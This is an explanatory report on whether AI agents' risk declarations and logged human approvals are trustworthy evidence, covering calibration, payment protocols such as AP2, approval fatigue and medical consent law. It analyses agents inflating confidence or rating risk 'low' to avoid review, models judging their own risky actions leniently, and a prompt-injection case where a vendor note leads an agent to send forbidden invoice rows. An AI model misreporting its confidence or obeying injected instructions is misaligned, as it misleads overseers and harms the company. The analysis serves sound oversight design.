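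*AgentTrust* (2026), a design for software that checks an agent's actions from outside, records risk separately from the checker's confidence. Risk runs from "none" to "critical" and confidence from 0 to 1, so "critical, 0.6" would mean that the action looks very dangerous but the checker isn't sure.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Nobody can test the word "low" this way until it has a number. Harrow & Pike might define it as fewer than one payment in 1,000 going wrong.

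The usual measure of a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

```
Brier score = average of (c - y)²

c = stated chance of success
y = 1 if the act succeeded, 0 if it failed
```

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated chance of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. If an agent gives each of ten payments a 0.9 chance of success and six succeed, each success adds 0.01 and each failure adds 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10, or 0.33. If the agent had said 0.6 each time, it would have scored 0.24. An agent that always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

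Under this rule, an agent does best by reporting its true chance of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) gives the general result, in terms of a reward equal to one minus the score. If the true chance of success is p and the agent reports c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The agent's report doesn't affect the first term, which is 0.24 here because p is 0.6. The second term is the penalty for misstating the chance, which is 0.09 if the agent reports 0.9 and zero if c equals p.

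If 60% of payments succeed, an agent that rates every payment 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which payments to check. The agent also needs discrimination, which means giving higher ratings to the payments that succeed. Researchers often measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen success was rated higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

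### The draft's miscalibration warning

Version 05 of Sato's draft includes a check for agents whose confidence doesn't fit their record. Over a window of ten or more declarations, the recorder counts those with a confidence of at least 0.80 and the requests that policy refused or that the software held for a person. If the ratio between the two counts exceeds a threshold, normally 0.40, the recorder logs a warning.

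The draft defines that ratio in three incompatible ways. The rule divides the number of confident declarations by the number of refusals and holds. The log format inverts that fraction. An explanatory sentence instead describes the share of confident declarations that ended in a refusal or a hold.

Suppose Harrow & Pike's agent makes ten declarations, five with high confidence and five with low. The policy permits all five high-confidence declarations and refuses three of the low-confidence ones.

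| Definition | Calculation | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | 5 / 3 = 1.67 | Yes |
| The log format | 3 / 5 = 0.60 | Yes |
| The explanation | 0 / 5 = 0 | No |

Only the last result makes sense. No confident declaration failed, and all three refusals were of payments the agent had doubts about, as expected from a well-calibrated agent. The log format gives a false alarm because it counts refusals of low-confidence requests. It would never miss an agent that the explanation's ratio would catch, since it counts all the same refusals and more, but the rule can. If an agent made two confident declarations and eight unconfident ones, and the policy refused all ten, the rule would give 2/10 and no warning.

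The ratio that fits the warning's stated purpose is:

```
confident declarations that policy refused
------------------------------------------
        all confident declarations
```

This leaves out holds because some of them happen when the agent itself asks for human review. An agent that is 85% sure of a payment and still asks Okafor to look at it has done nothing wrong, but Sato's count treats the hold as a failure. Training an agent to avoid these warnings would teach it to ask for help less often.

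Even the corrected ratio is based on refusals, which are a poor measure of harm. Only payments that the policy permits can do damage, and the ratio counts all of them as successes. The Lindqvist payment, declared at 0.93 and permitted, would improve the agent's record. A policy may also refuse harmless acts, such as a correct payment one dollar over a limit.

Sato calls the warning the main way to detect inflated confidence, but it can catch inflation only when the policy still denies permission. If the policy uses the confidence level to decide, an agent that raises its declared confidence from 0.60 to 0.80 may get permission because of the higher number, and that permission then counts as evidence that the number was right. A companion design that Sato mentions would instead compare declared confidence with actual outcomes.

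A risk rating can be checked by calculating the share of payments rated "low" that later turned out to be wrong, according to suppliers' complaints and the bank's recalls. A window of ten is far too small for this. Harrow & Pike would need about 3,000 "low" payments without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong.

### How well agents predict their own success

Researchers have mostly tested agents on programming, where a computer can check the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a copy of each model read 100 tasks and the relevant code, without changing anything, and predicted whether an agent running on the same model would succeed. The last column shows what a forecaster would have scored by giving the model's true success rate every time:

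| Model | Average prediction | Actual success | Brier score | Score for always giving the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 0.34 | 0.20 |

All three did worse than if they had said 50% every time. Their discrimination was between 0.53 and 0.64, not far above guesswork.

An auditor with enough history can correct for an agent's overconfidence, but not for a poor ability to tell good work from bad. When GPT-5.2-Codex judged finished work, adjusting its estimates to fit past results cut the typical gap between stated and actual success rates to about one percentage point, but the adjusted estimates were no better at separating successes from failures. If Harrow & Pike learned that a 0.9 rating from its agent meant a 40% chance of success, it still wouldn't know which payments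 to stop.

More recent results are better, at least for a stronger model. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of command-line tasks. Two small models were off by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so a confidence level means little to a reader who doesn't know which model produced it.

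The timing of an agent's rating within a session may also matter. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for a new estimate of their chance of success after every tool call, expecting the estimates to improve. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the task progressed. In another experiment, models could accept or decline jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Their choices were sensible given their estimates, so the poor results came from the estimates being too high.

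### How well agents judge harm

Predicting success on a programming task is different from noticing that an act will hurt someone. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice harm, using office tasks in which no single screen reveals the danger. In one task, the agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

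The researchers paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the last page before it confirmed a booking, roughly when an agent would file a declaration, and asked it whether the action should go ahead. Its answer was to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the relevant fact about the client was in the booking site's own record, but in only 2% to 14% if the fact had appeared in an email several screens earlier. When models with reasoning switched on were given all the relevant pages together, their answer was to stop in 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of harmless ones.

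In the Lindqvist payment, the agent reads the email first and rates the risk later, while filling in a payment form that shows an amount and an account number. A "low" rating at that point may mean only that the form looked normal.

The strongest models did much better at avoiding harm. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none of the harmful actions in the main version of the test, but it stopped before finishing 21% of the harmless tasks.

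Models also rate their own actions leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate the risk or quality of an action, either in the conversation where it appeared as their own or in a fresh one. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak was its own. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code appeared as its own. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to arise because the action is in the model's own preceding output.

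Khullar and colleagues conclude that the bias is strongest when a model acts and rates the act in the same reply. Sato's draft comes close to this by using a single call. The tests were simple and the models are no longer the newest, but a company can easily avoid most of the problem by asking for the rating in a fresh conversation.

### The incentive to rate low

An agent can make these errors without any motive, but a rule that sends every payment rated above "low" to Okafor would give it a motive to rate payments "low". Holding payments because the agent gave candid reasons would discourage candour in the same way.

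Training with the Brier score can greatly reduce this problem under the right conditions. Hathidara rewarded a small model for estimates that matched the actual outcomes of tasks in a text-based household game. The typical gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to under 12. The model mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This is an exception to the rule that training on a field makes it weaker evidence, because the reward depended on actual outcomes.

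The exception no longer holds if the declared number also determines whether a payment goes through. Suppose a policy refuses payments for which the agent declares a number below 0.75, and the agent earns one point for each successful payment on top of the calibration reward. If its honest estimate is 0.60, declaring 0.75 lowers its calibration reward by an average of 0.15², or 0.0225 points, but gives it a 60% chance of earning a point it could not otherwise earn.

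The company may prefer low ratings too, because reviews take staff time and a recorded "high" could later help prove that the company foresaw the danger. If it chooses between two versions of an agent by how rarely they interrupt Okafor, it may unintentionally pick the one that underrates risk.

### Letting someone else do the rating

One alternative is to fix the rating in advance by type of tool. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a weight of 0.5 to reading internal data and 5.0 to irreversible acts such as wire transfers. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), three language models independently rate each tool from 1 to 5 based on its name and description, and people check the larger disagreements. An agent can't lower such a rating by what it says, but every wire transfer gets the same rating, whether it goes to Brandt's usual account or to Lindqvist's new one.

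Other designs rate the particular act or plan. *NEXUS* (2026) uses a small statistical model to score the risk of an agent's plan from features such as its cost and whether it includes irreversible steps. The designers adjusted the scores to match how often plans were actually unsafe, but they used 428 synthetic examples, which may not resemble a company's own payments.

A second copy of the agent's own model can also rate the risk of its actions. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a separate copy reviewed each action an agent proposed and could reject it. Another component first summarised the situation in general terms, because models recognised over 98% of risks in that form but only 60% to 88% in full transcripts. Together, the two components cut risky actions by 55.3%. The models are now old, but the result suggests that a separate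 rater can be useful without being a stronger model.

Harrow & Pike's second rater would need to see the email itself and the account number already on file for Lindqvist. If it received only the agent's declaration, it would read "supplier sent new bank details" and start from the same mistake as the agent. It should also have its own track record, which a lawyer would need anyway to present its rating as something like an expert's opinion.

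The recorder could then store both ratings and the name of whoever gave each. If the agent had entered "low" and the second rater had entered "high, account differs from the one on file", Harrow & Pike would have had a specific reason to call Lindqvist before 09:14:23.

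## What a logged approval proves

The last line of record AP-20931 names M. Okafor, finance manager, as the person who approved the Lindqvist payment. An insurer or a judge could take that line to mean any of four things:

1. Click: someone pressed a button to confirm.
2. Authority: that person was Okafor, and Harrow & Pike allowed her to approve payments of this size.
3. Scope: she approved this act with these details, 48,200 dollars to the account ending 7719.
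4. Understanding: she knew what she was approving, including that the account was new.

A sign-in log can support the claim that a particular person clicked "approve", and a list of spending limits can support the claim that they had the authority to do so. The scope of the approval depends on what it was attached to. No record directly shows whether the person understood what they were approving.

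A log may list a command as approved even though nobody clicked to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of its coding agent had at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. If a company's software then logs later commands as "approved", the entry refers to an old click about a different command, or to no click.

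### A confirmation and a grant

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses two invented emails to distinguish a click from an approval with a definite scope. Both emails come from the firm that sent tx-31. The firm requires a grant from the authorization server for each external email with an attachment. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. A grant the agent obtains on its own behalf doesn't count.

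| | Email tx-19 | Email tx-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Names grant g-5531 | Confirmation by Alvarez in the agent's chat interface |
| Authorization server's log | Alvarez approved g-5531 for this recipient and attachment at 10:02:11 | No grant |
| Mail gateway's log | Delivered at 10:02:15, same recipient and attachment | Delivered to an outside press address |
| Verdict | Complied | Violated the policy |

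The agent could have written any grant number in its own log. The verdict on tx-19 is reliable because the server and the gateway, which other teams run, independently recorded the same recipient and hash.

The logged confirmation for tx-23 consists only of a name and a time, and the agent's own software wrote it. Alvarez may well have pressed the button and wanted the email to go, but the record doesn't prove it. If the server's log is complete, the missing grant is enough to establish a violation, whatever Alvarez intended. The paper cites an IETF working group draft, the AI Identity Management System, which also holds that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft's minimum audit fields leave out details such as the recipient, so a log could follow the draft and still not show what an approval covered.

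The paper also proves that an auditor can't find the policy "supported" without an independent record of this kind. The reasoning is the same as for a payment missing from the log. If the agent's log is the only evidence that a person approved an email, the log would look the same if nobody had approved it and the agent's software had logged a confirmation anyway.

The argument also applies if the server recorded an approval but not the recipient, because the person could have approved sending the file to someone else. The approval, with every detail the policy depends on, therefore has to be in a record that the agent's side doesn't write.

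Treating a logged approval as proof assumes that the owner of the signed-in account gave it. Someone with a stolen password could have given it instead, so showing who clicked and whether they had the authority to approve requires separate evidence. Like a patient's signature on a consent form, the approval also doesn't show what the person understood.

Accountants have a similar rule that one person approves a payment, another makes it, and someone records the approval independently. Harrow & Pike's agent made the payment and entered the approver's name.

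### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to shopping. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods, and the payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them.

A mandate may be closed or open. A closed mandate is tied to one transaction. An open mandate contains limits that a later transaction must meet, along with a public key that identifies the agent allowed to use it.

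The user approves mandates on a trusted surface, such as a confirmation screen on a phone. This is the only part of the system that a language model is not allowed to run. Ordinary code with predictable behavior must display each mandate's contents and handle the approval, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker.

When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The merchant sends the agent a signed description of the checkout, including goods and price.
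2. The agent writes the two mandates, each containing a hash of that description.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the user and, once the user agrees, returns signed, closed mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which holds the user's payment details. The provider checks it and releases a credential for this purchase.
5. The agent passes the credential and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the checkout it created and starts the payment.
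6. The merchant and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

When the user is absent, their approval comes earlier and covers less. AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a companion document, gives an example of an open mandate for one pair of gold sneakers from one shop, valid for an hour. The user approves it on a trusted surface, and the company that provides the agent signs it. The agent finds the shoes, writes a closed mandate and signs it with its own key. The merchant checks both signatures and whether the purchase stays within every limit. The agent can't present another open mandate unless the merchant rejected its previous attempt, which prevents it from buying twice on one permission.

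An open mandate therefore proves that the user approved the limits, but not that she saw the final purchase. If Okafor had signed "pay invoices from existing suppliers up to 50,000 dollars", she would have authorized a class of payments without seeing account 7719.

In a dispute, the investigator collects both mandates and both receipts, then:

- recomputes the hash of the merchant's checkout description;
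- repeats the merchant's checks on the checkout mandate, including any limits;
- confirms that the payment mandate belongs to the same checkout;
- confirms that each receipt contains the hash of its mandate.

If everything matches, AP2 treats the mandates as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. The checks are strong evidence of scope, because nobody can change the amount or the goods after the signature without being detected. But the mandates show what the user saw only if the surface displayed their contents properly. In the AP2 example of a 150-dollar rabbit, the agent supplies the text for the confirmation screen and the mandate's contents separately. The specification's list of dispute checks doesn't include comparing the two, so an investigator should compare them too.

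A logged approval's value as evidence also depends on who vouches for the surface. In one arrangement, an outside issuer does, for instance by giving the user a digital payment credential. In another, the agent's provider runs the surface and signs the mandates with its own key, which it must keep away from the agent. Under the second arrangement, if Harrow & Pike sued the company that sold it the agent, the evidence that Okafor had approved would come from that company. One company may even fill all five of the protocol's roles, leaving no independent writer.

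AP2 is for shop purchases rather than suppliers' invoices, but its signed checkout suggests a defence for Harrow & Pike. A fraudster can forge an email from Lindqvist but not Lindqvist's digital signature. If Harrow & Pike had already held Lindqvist's genuine public key and accepted bank details only with a matching signature, it would have rejected the new account.

### Verifiable Intent and the move to FIDO

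In March 2026, Mastercard introduced a related system, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase. The system shares only the details each party needs, so a shop can check its own part without seeing everything the user told the agent.

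In April the two companies contributed their systems to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the transfer as a way to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. According to FIDO Alliance (2026), a payments working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review both contributions and develop them into specifications. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 sets out how the parties define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence each party can check.

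Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would give the parties to a payment access to what the consumer had authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). There is no settled standard yet. In September, Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, wrote in *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the question of how to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction was still unresolved.

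### From the request to the mandate

In both systems, "intent" means the user's intent, but the agent writes the mandate. A user might say "pay Lindqvist's latest invoice", and the agent turns that into an amount, a payee and perhaps some limits. AP2 leaves the details of that step out of scope. If the agent misreads the request and the user signs without noticing, every signature will still verify, and the mandate will record the agent's mistake as the user's intent.

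Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, study this step in a different system, which derives a short-lived certificate from the user's request and blocks tool calls that don't fit it. They distinguish what the user wrote, the software's interpretation of it, and the part of that interpretation that company policy allows. Only the first comes from the user. In their tests with real models, the system completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted more authority than the request justified at rates of 9% to 27%, all in drafts it never carried out. A stricter version removed these errors but made the system much less useful. They conclude that the main remaining problem is how precisely the certificate captures the request.

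An investigator needs the user's original words to check this step, so a company that keeps the signed mandate should also keep the conversation that led to it.

The protocol also does not specify how to resolve disputes, how long the parties must keep the mandates, or how an investigator obtains them. Two people could accept the same verified mandate and still disagree about who should pay, since one might argue that the signature settles the matter and the other that the screen was misleading.

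### Whether people read what they approve

People who get many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. Both make a logged approval weaker evidence that the person understood what they approved.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much the wording of a request matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, but the file contains the invoice rows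 that the user had ruled out sending.

Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. The last column of the table is calculated from their results, assuming that 10% of all requests are unsafe.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Unsafe share of approved requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 6.3% |
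| The exact details of the act | 43.3% | 90.0% | 5.1% |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 4.0% |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.0% |

With a short description, an approval lowers the chance that a request is unsafe only from 10% to 6.3%. The consequence summary seems to do better than the log, but the difference could be due to chance. People answered 57.1% of questions about the requests correctly with the short description and 81.7% with the summary, so even with the best prompt, some were still mistaken about what they were approving.

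The scenario also shows a limit of authorization tied to exact details. A grant naming the auditor and the file's hash would have matched the email. But a hash doesn't reveal a file's contents, so the approver could have authorized this exact act without knowing that it broke the user's rule.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that if an approval prompt shows only the model's description, a dangerous command can appear with a reassuring explanation. It recommends putting the harness's own warning first, on a separate labelled line.

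Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, because people may be reluctant to admit carelessness.

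In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people review an agent's code, which sometimes contained a hidden defect. They failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the finished work 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's testimony that she had checked and felt sure is therefore weak evidence that she had checked well. Time spent was a better sign, since people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

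People's vigilance also faded quickly. Right after a task with an obvious failure, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. If a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11.

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic, which published them in August to support replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. Users of its coding agent approved 97% of prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic figure that Salerno and colleagues cite. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they were willing to refuse requests that called for some thought.

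Anthropic also commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real developers, so developers guarding their own systems may refuse more often. That difference less easily explains the decline within sessions.

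People outside the software industry also often approve agent actions they never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these extras. Another group could set standing rules in advance, but mostly chose "ask me" and then approved 67% of the extras they were asked about. Both groups reported feeling a high degree of control. An approval was not necessarily a lapse, since some people may have welcomed the extra help. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

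Earlier studies this year found problems with the prompts as well as the people. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask "Allow this action?" with no context, and that many others show a raw command, which only technical users can judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

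The EU AI Act requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of either.

### What Okafor's name proves

On its own, the last line of record AP-20931 proves only that the agent entered Okafor's name. But she accepts that she approved the invoice a week earlier, and the company's accounting system should have its own record of the approval. That record would establish that she clicked to approve it and, if her spending limit was above 48,200 dollars, that she had the authority to do so.

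Okafor's approval could not have covered account 7719. She gave it a week before the payment, and the email with the new account did not arrive until the morning of the payment. The dates are enough to establish this, so no one needs to ask what she was thinking. The company that sold the agent could still argue that she had approved the debt to Lindqvist, but not that she had approved sending the money to this account.

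Suppose instead that she had approved the payment at 09:10 that morning on a screen showing the account number, and that an independent server had logged the approval with the amount and the account. The scope of her approval would then be settled, and the dispute would be about what she understood. An investigator would need to know exactly what the screen showed. If it repeated the agent's declaration, "supplier sent new bank details" and "risk: low", it would have passed the agent's mistake on to her. If it warned that the account differed from the one on file and that nobody had called Lindqvist, she would find it much harder to claim that she had no reason to check.

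The server should therefore store what the screen showed, which software wrote each line, and when the request opened and closed. An approval after two seconds would be good evidence that Okafor didn't compare the account numbers, but an approval after forty seconds would be only weak evidence that she did, since she might have been answering the phone.

Harrow & Pike could get better evidence by requiring the approver to enter something she would know only if she had checked, such as whom she spoke to at Lindqvist and when. She could make up an answer, but the phone company's records would show whether anyone had called.

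## Signed consent forms in medicine

Doctors and courts have dealt for decades with patients who sign consent forms without understanding them. If surgery goes badly, a court may have to decide whether the patient knew what she was agreeing to. Some American states give the signed form special legal force, so their experience is a guide to what might happen if a legislature did the same for logged approvals.

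### What counts as consent

In 1959, Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain, had an operation on his spine. His surgeon, Spence, hadn't told him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. His mother signed a consent form only after the operation. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches nine years later.

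In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described true consent as "the informed exercise of a choice". On that view, a signed form can only be evidence of consent. It is better evidence that the patient gave permission than that the patient understood the risks. The difference matters legally because surgery without permission may be battery, while a doctor who gets permission without explaining the risks may be negligent.

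Judges can't observe what a patient understood, so they mostly examine what the doctor disclosed. The D.C. Circuit held that doctors must disclose material risks, which are those a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely find significant when deciding. Even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her this, expecting that she would ask for a caesarean if she knew. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby suffered a catastrophic injury from lack of oxygen. The court held that the obstetrician should have told her. It added that whether a risk is material depends on the kind of harm, the alternatives and what matters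 to the patient, as well as on the percentage. A doctor doesn't meet the duty to inform by reciting technical details, let alone by "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form".

### What a signed form proves by law

Washington, Texas and Florida all attach a presumption to a signed form, but they presume different things:

| | Washington | Texas | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns the presumption | A signed form describing the treatment, expected results, alternatives and serious risks in understandable language | A signed and witnessed form listing the risks a state panel has chosen | A signed form, plus an adequate explanation |
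| What the court presumes | The patient gave informed consent | The doctor met the duty to disclose | The consent was valid |
| What defeats it | Evidence that informed consent was more likely absent than present | Proof that the form is invalid, such as a forged signature | Contrary evidence, of a kind the statute doesn't specify |

Under Washington's *RCW 7.70.060*, a signed consent form is "prima facie evidence" of informed consent, so it is enough to prove consent unless the patient rebuts it. A patient may also sign a statement that she chooses not to be told the details. Doctors get stronger protection if they discuss the options using an approved decision aid, such as a video or website that presents benefits and harms evenly, and the patient signs an acknowledgment of that discussion. She then has to meet a higher standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, to rebut the presumption.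 Patients cannot use the absence of a form as evidence that the doctor failed to obtain consent.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a panel of seven doctors, three lawyers and three members of the public decides which procedures require a warning and which risks the warning must include. If a doctor uses the prescribed disclosure, the judge must tell the jury to presume that the doctor met the duty to warn. If the doctor fails to give a required warning, the jury must presume negligence, although the doctor can argue that there was an emergency or that disclosure wasn't medically feasible.

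Both presumptions are rebuttable under the statute, but the first is very hard to rebut. In *Earle v. Ratliff* (1999), a spine patient had signed a form listing the panel's risks, and he offered an expert's opinion that his surgeon should have disclosed other risks too. The Texas Supreme Court held that the expert's opinion could not defeat the presumption. The patient would have had to show that the form was invalid, for example because his signature was forged or he lacked the capacity to sign. The panel's list for spine operations then had six items, including "impaired muscle function" but not the word "paralysis", and a Texan in Canterbury's position who had signed that form could not have complained about the wording.

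A former Florida statute made a signed consent "conclusively" valid unless the doctor had obtained the signature by fraud. Rosann Cunningham had signed a release stating that her surgeon, Parikh, had explained the risks, but the release didn't name any of them. The trial judge told the jury that a written consent from a competent person was conclusively valid, and Cunningham lost. In *Cunningham v. Parikh* (1985), the District Court of Appeal of Florida struck the rule down. The court reasoned that a doctor can fail to inform a patient simply by staying silent, so a patient who is allowed to prove only fraud has no fair way to respond.

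The Supreme Court of Florida, in *Parikh v. Cunningham* (1986), upheld the statute by reading it more narrowly. The presumption covered only a consent that also met the statute's requirements for an adequate explanation, so it "may only follow, and not replace" a jury's finding on that point. Cunningham got a new trial. This reading is fair to patients, but the presumption then adds little, since the doctor must first prove most of what the court would presume. The current text, in the Florida Senate's *Florida Medical Consent Law* (2024), makes the presumption rebuttable and keeps the same requirements. The doctor must have followed accepted practice and given enough information for a reasonable person to have a general understanding of the procedure, its alternatives and its substantial risks. Alternatively, the doctor can show that the patient would reasonably have had the procedure anyway.

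### What patients understood after signing

In 1980, Cassileth, Zupkis and colleagues tested 200 cancer patients within a day of their signing consent forms for treatment. Only 60% understood the purpose and nature of the procedure, 55% could name even one major risk, and 40% had read the form carefully. A signature alone would therefore have given a court little evidence that a patient could name a major risk a day later.

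Later results vary widely. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies of people who had agreed to join clinical trials or had enrolled their children. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 7% of 163 participants understood the side effects. In a study of 1,835 people in Botswana, 87% to 94% answered questions about risk correctly, but the questions were true or false, so guessing would have got about 50% right. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that patients in routine care probably understand no more than trial participants, who tend to get fuller explanations. That is plausible, but their review didn't measure it.

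Most of these tests measure memory. A patient may understand a risk when she signs and forget it a week later, so a low score doesn't prove that her consent was uninformed. In one Canadian study from the review, researchers tested people two months to five years after they had agreed to take part.

Patients' confidence in their understanding is a poor measure of what they understand. Among 105 Argentine patients in the same review, 51.4% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) report higher scores among 275 Romanian adults, who correctly answered an average of 6.81 out of 8 questions about an imaginary procedure. Their ratings of their own understanding still matched their scores only moderately. These volunteers were mostly young and university-educated, and had no illness to worry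 about.

Better forms can improve understanding. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, gave 334 volunteers one of three descriptions of the same stroke drug trial. Those who read the original 21-page form answered 65.7% of questions correctly, compared with 79.3% for those who read a 14-page version with simpler words, shorter sentences and tables. Readers of a three-page version scored 69.3%, which was not reliably better than the original. About 95% of volunteers felt well informed, whichever form they had read.

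Electronic consent also helps patients understand, mainly because it often comes with a better explanation. *The use of e-consent in surgery and application to neurosurgery* (Baig Mirza, Khoja and colleagues, 2023) combined results from studies of surgical patients, including 44 randomised trials with 4,985 participants, and found that electronic tools improved patients' knowledge. Many of these tools were videos or interactive programs, so the results don't show that signing on a screen is better than signing on paper. In *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* (2023), none of 20 studies comparing electronic with paper consent found worse overall understanding with electronic consent.

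Hospitals are now testing language models for the same purpose. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, found some evidence from small randomised trials that AI-assisted patients understood the risks better. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) describes a Korean study of liver surgery in which a model shortened the sentences of a consent form, but reviewers rated the shortened version's descriptions of the risks lower. A company that lets a model simplify its approval screens should check that the warnings are still there.

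### Did legal protection make the forms worse?

Critics complain that hospitals now write consent forms to defend against lawsuits instead of for the patient, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. In a 1998 study that Temple Health summarises, 461 of 616 American forms required more than a twelfth-grade reading level. Emanuel and colleagues blame the length of research forms partly on too much concern with legal protection, and partly on standard passages that ethics boards insist on but never test for clarity. In Poland, according to *Written Informed Consent* (2021), lawyers often prepare generic forms with blanks for the doctor to fill in. Most patients in Cassileth's study thought the forms existed to protect doctors.

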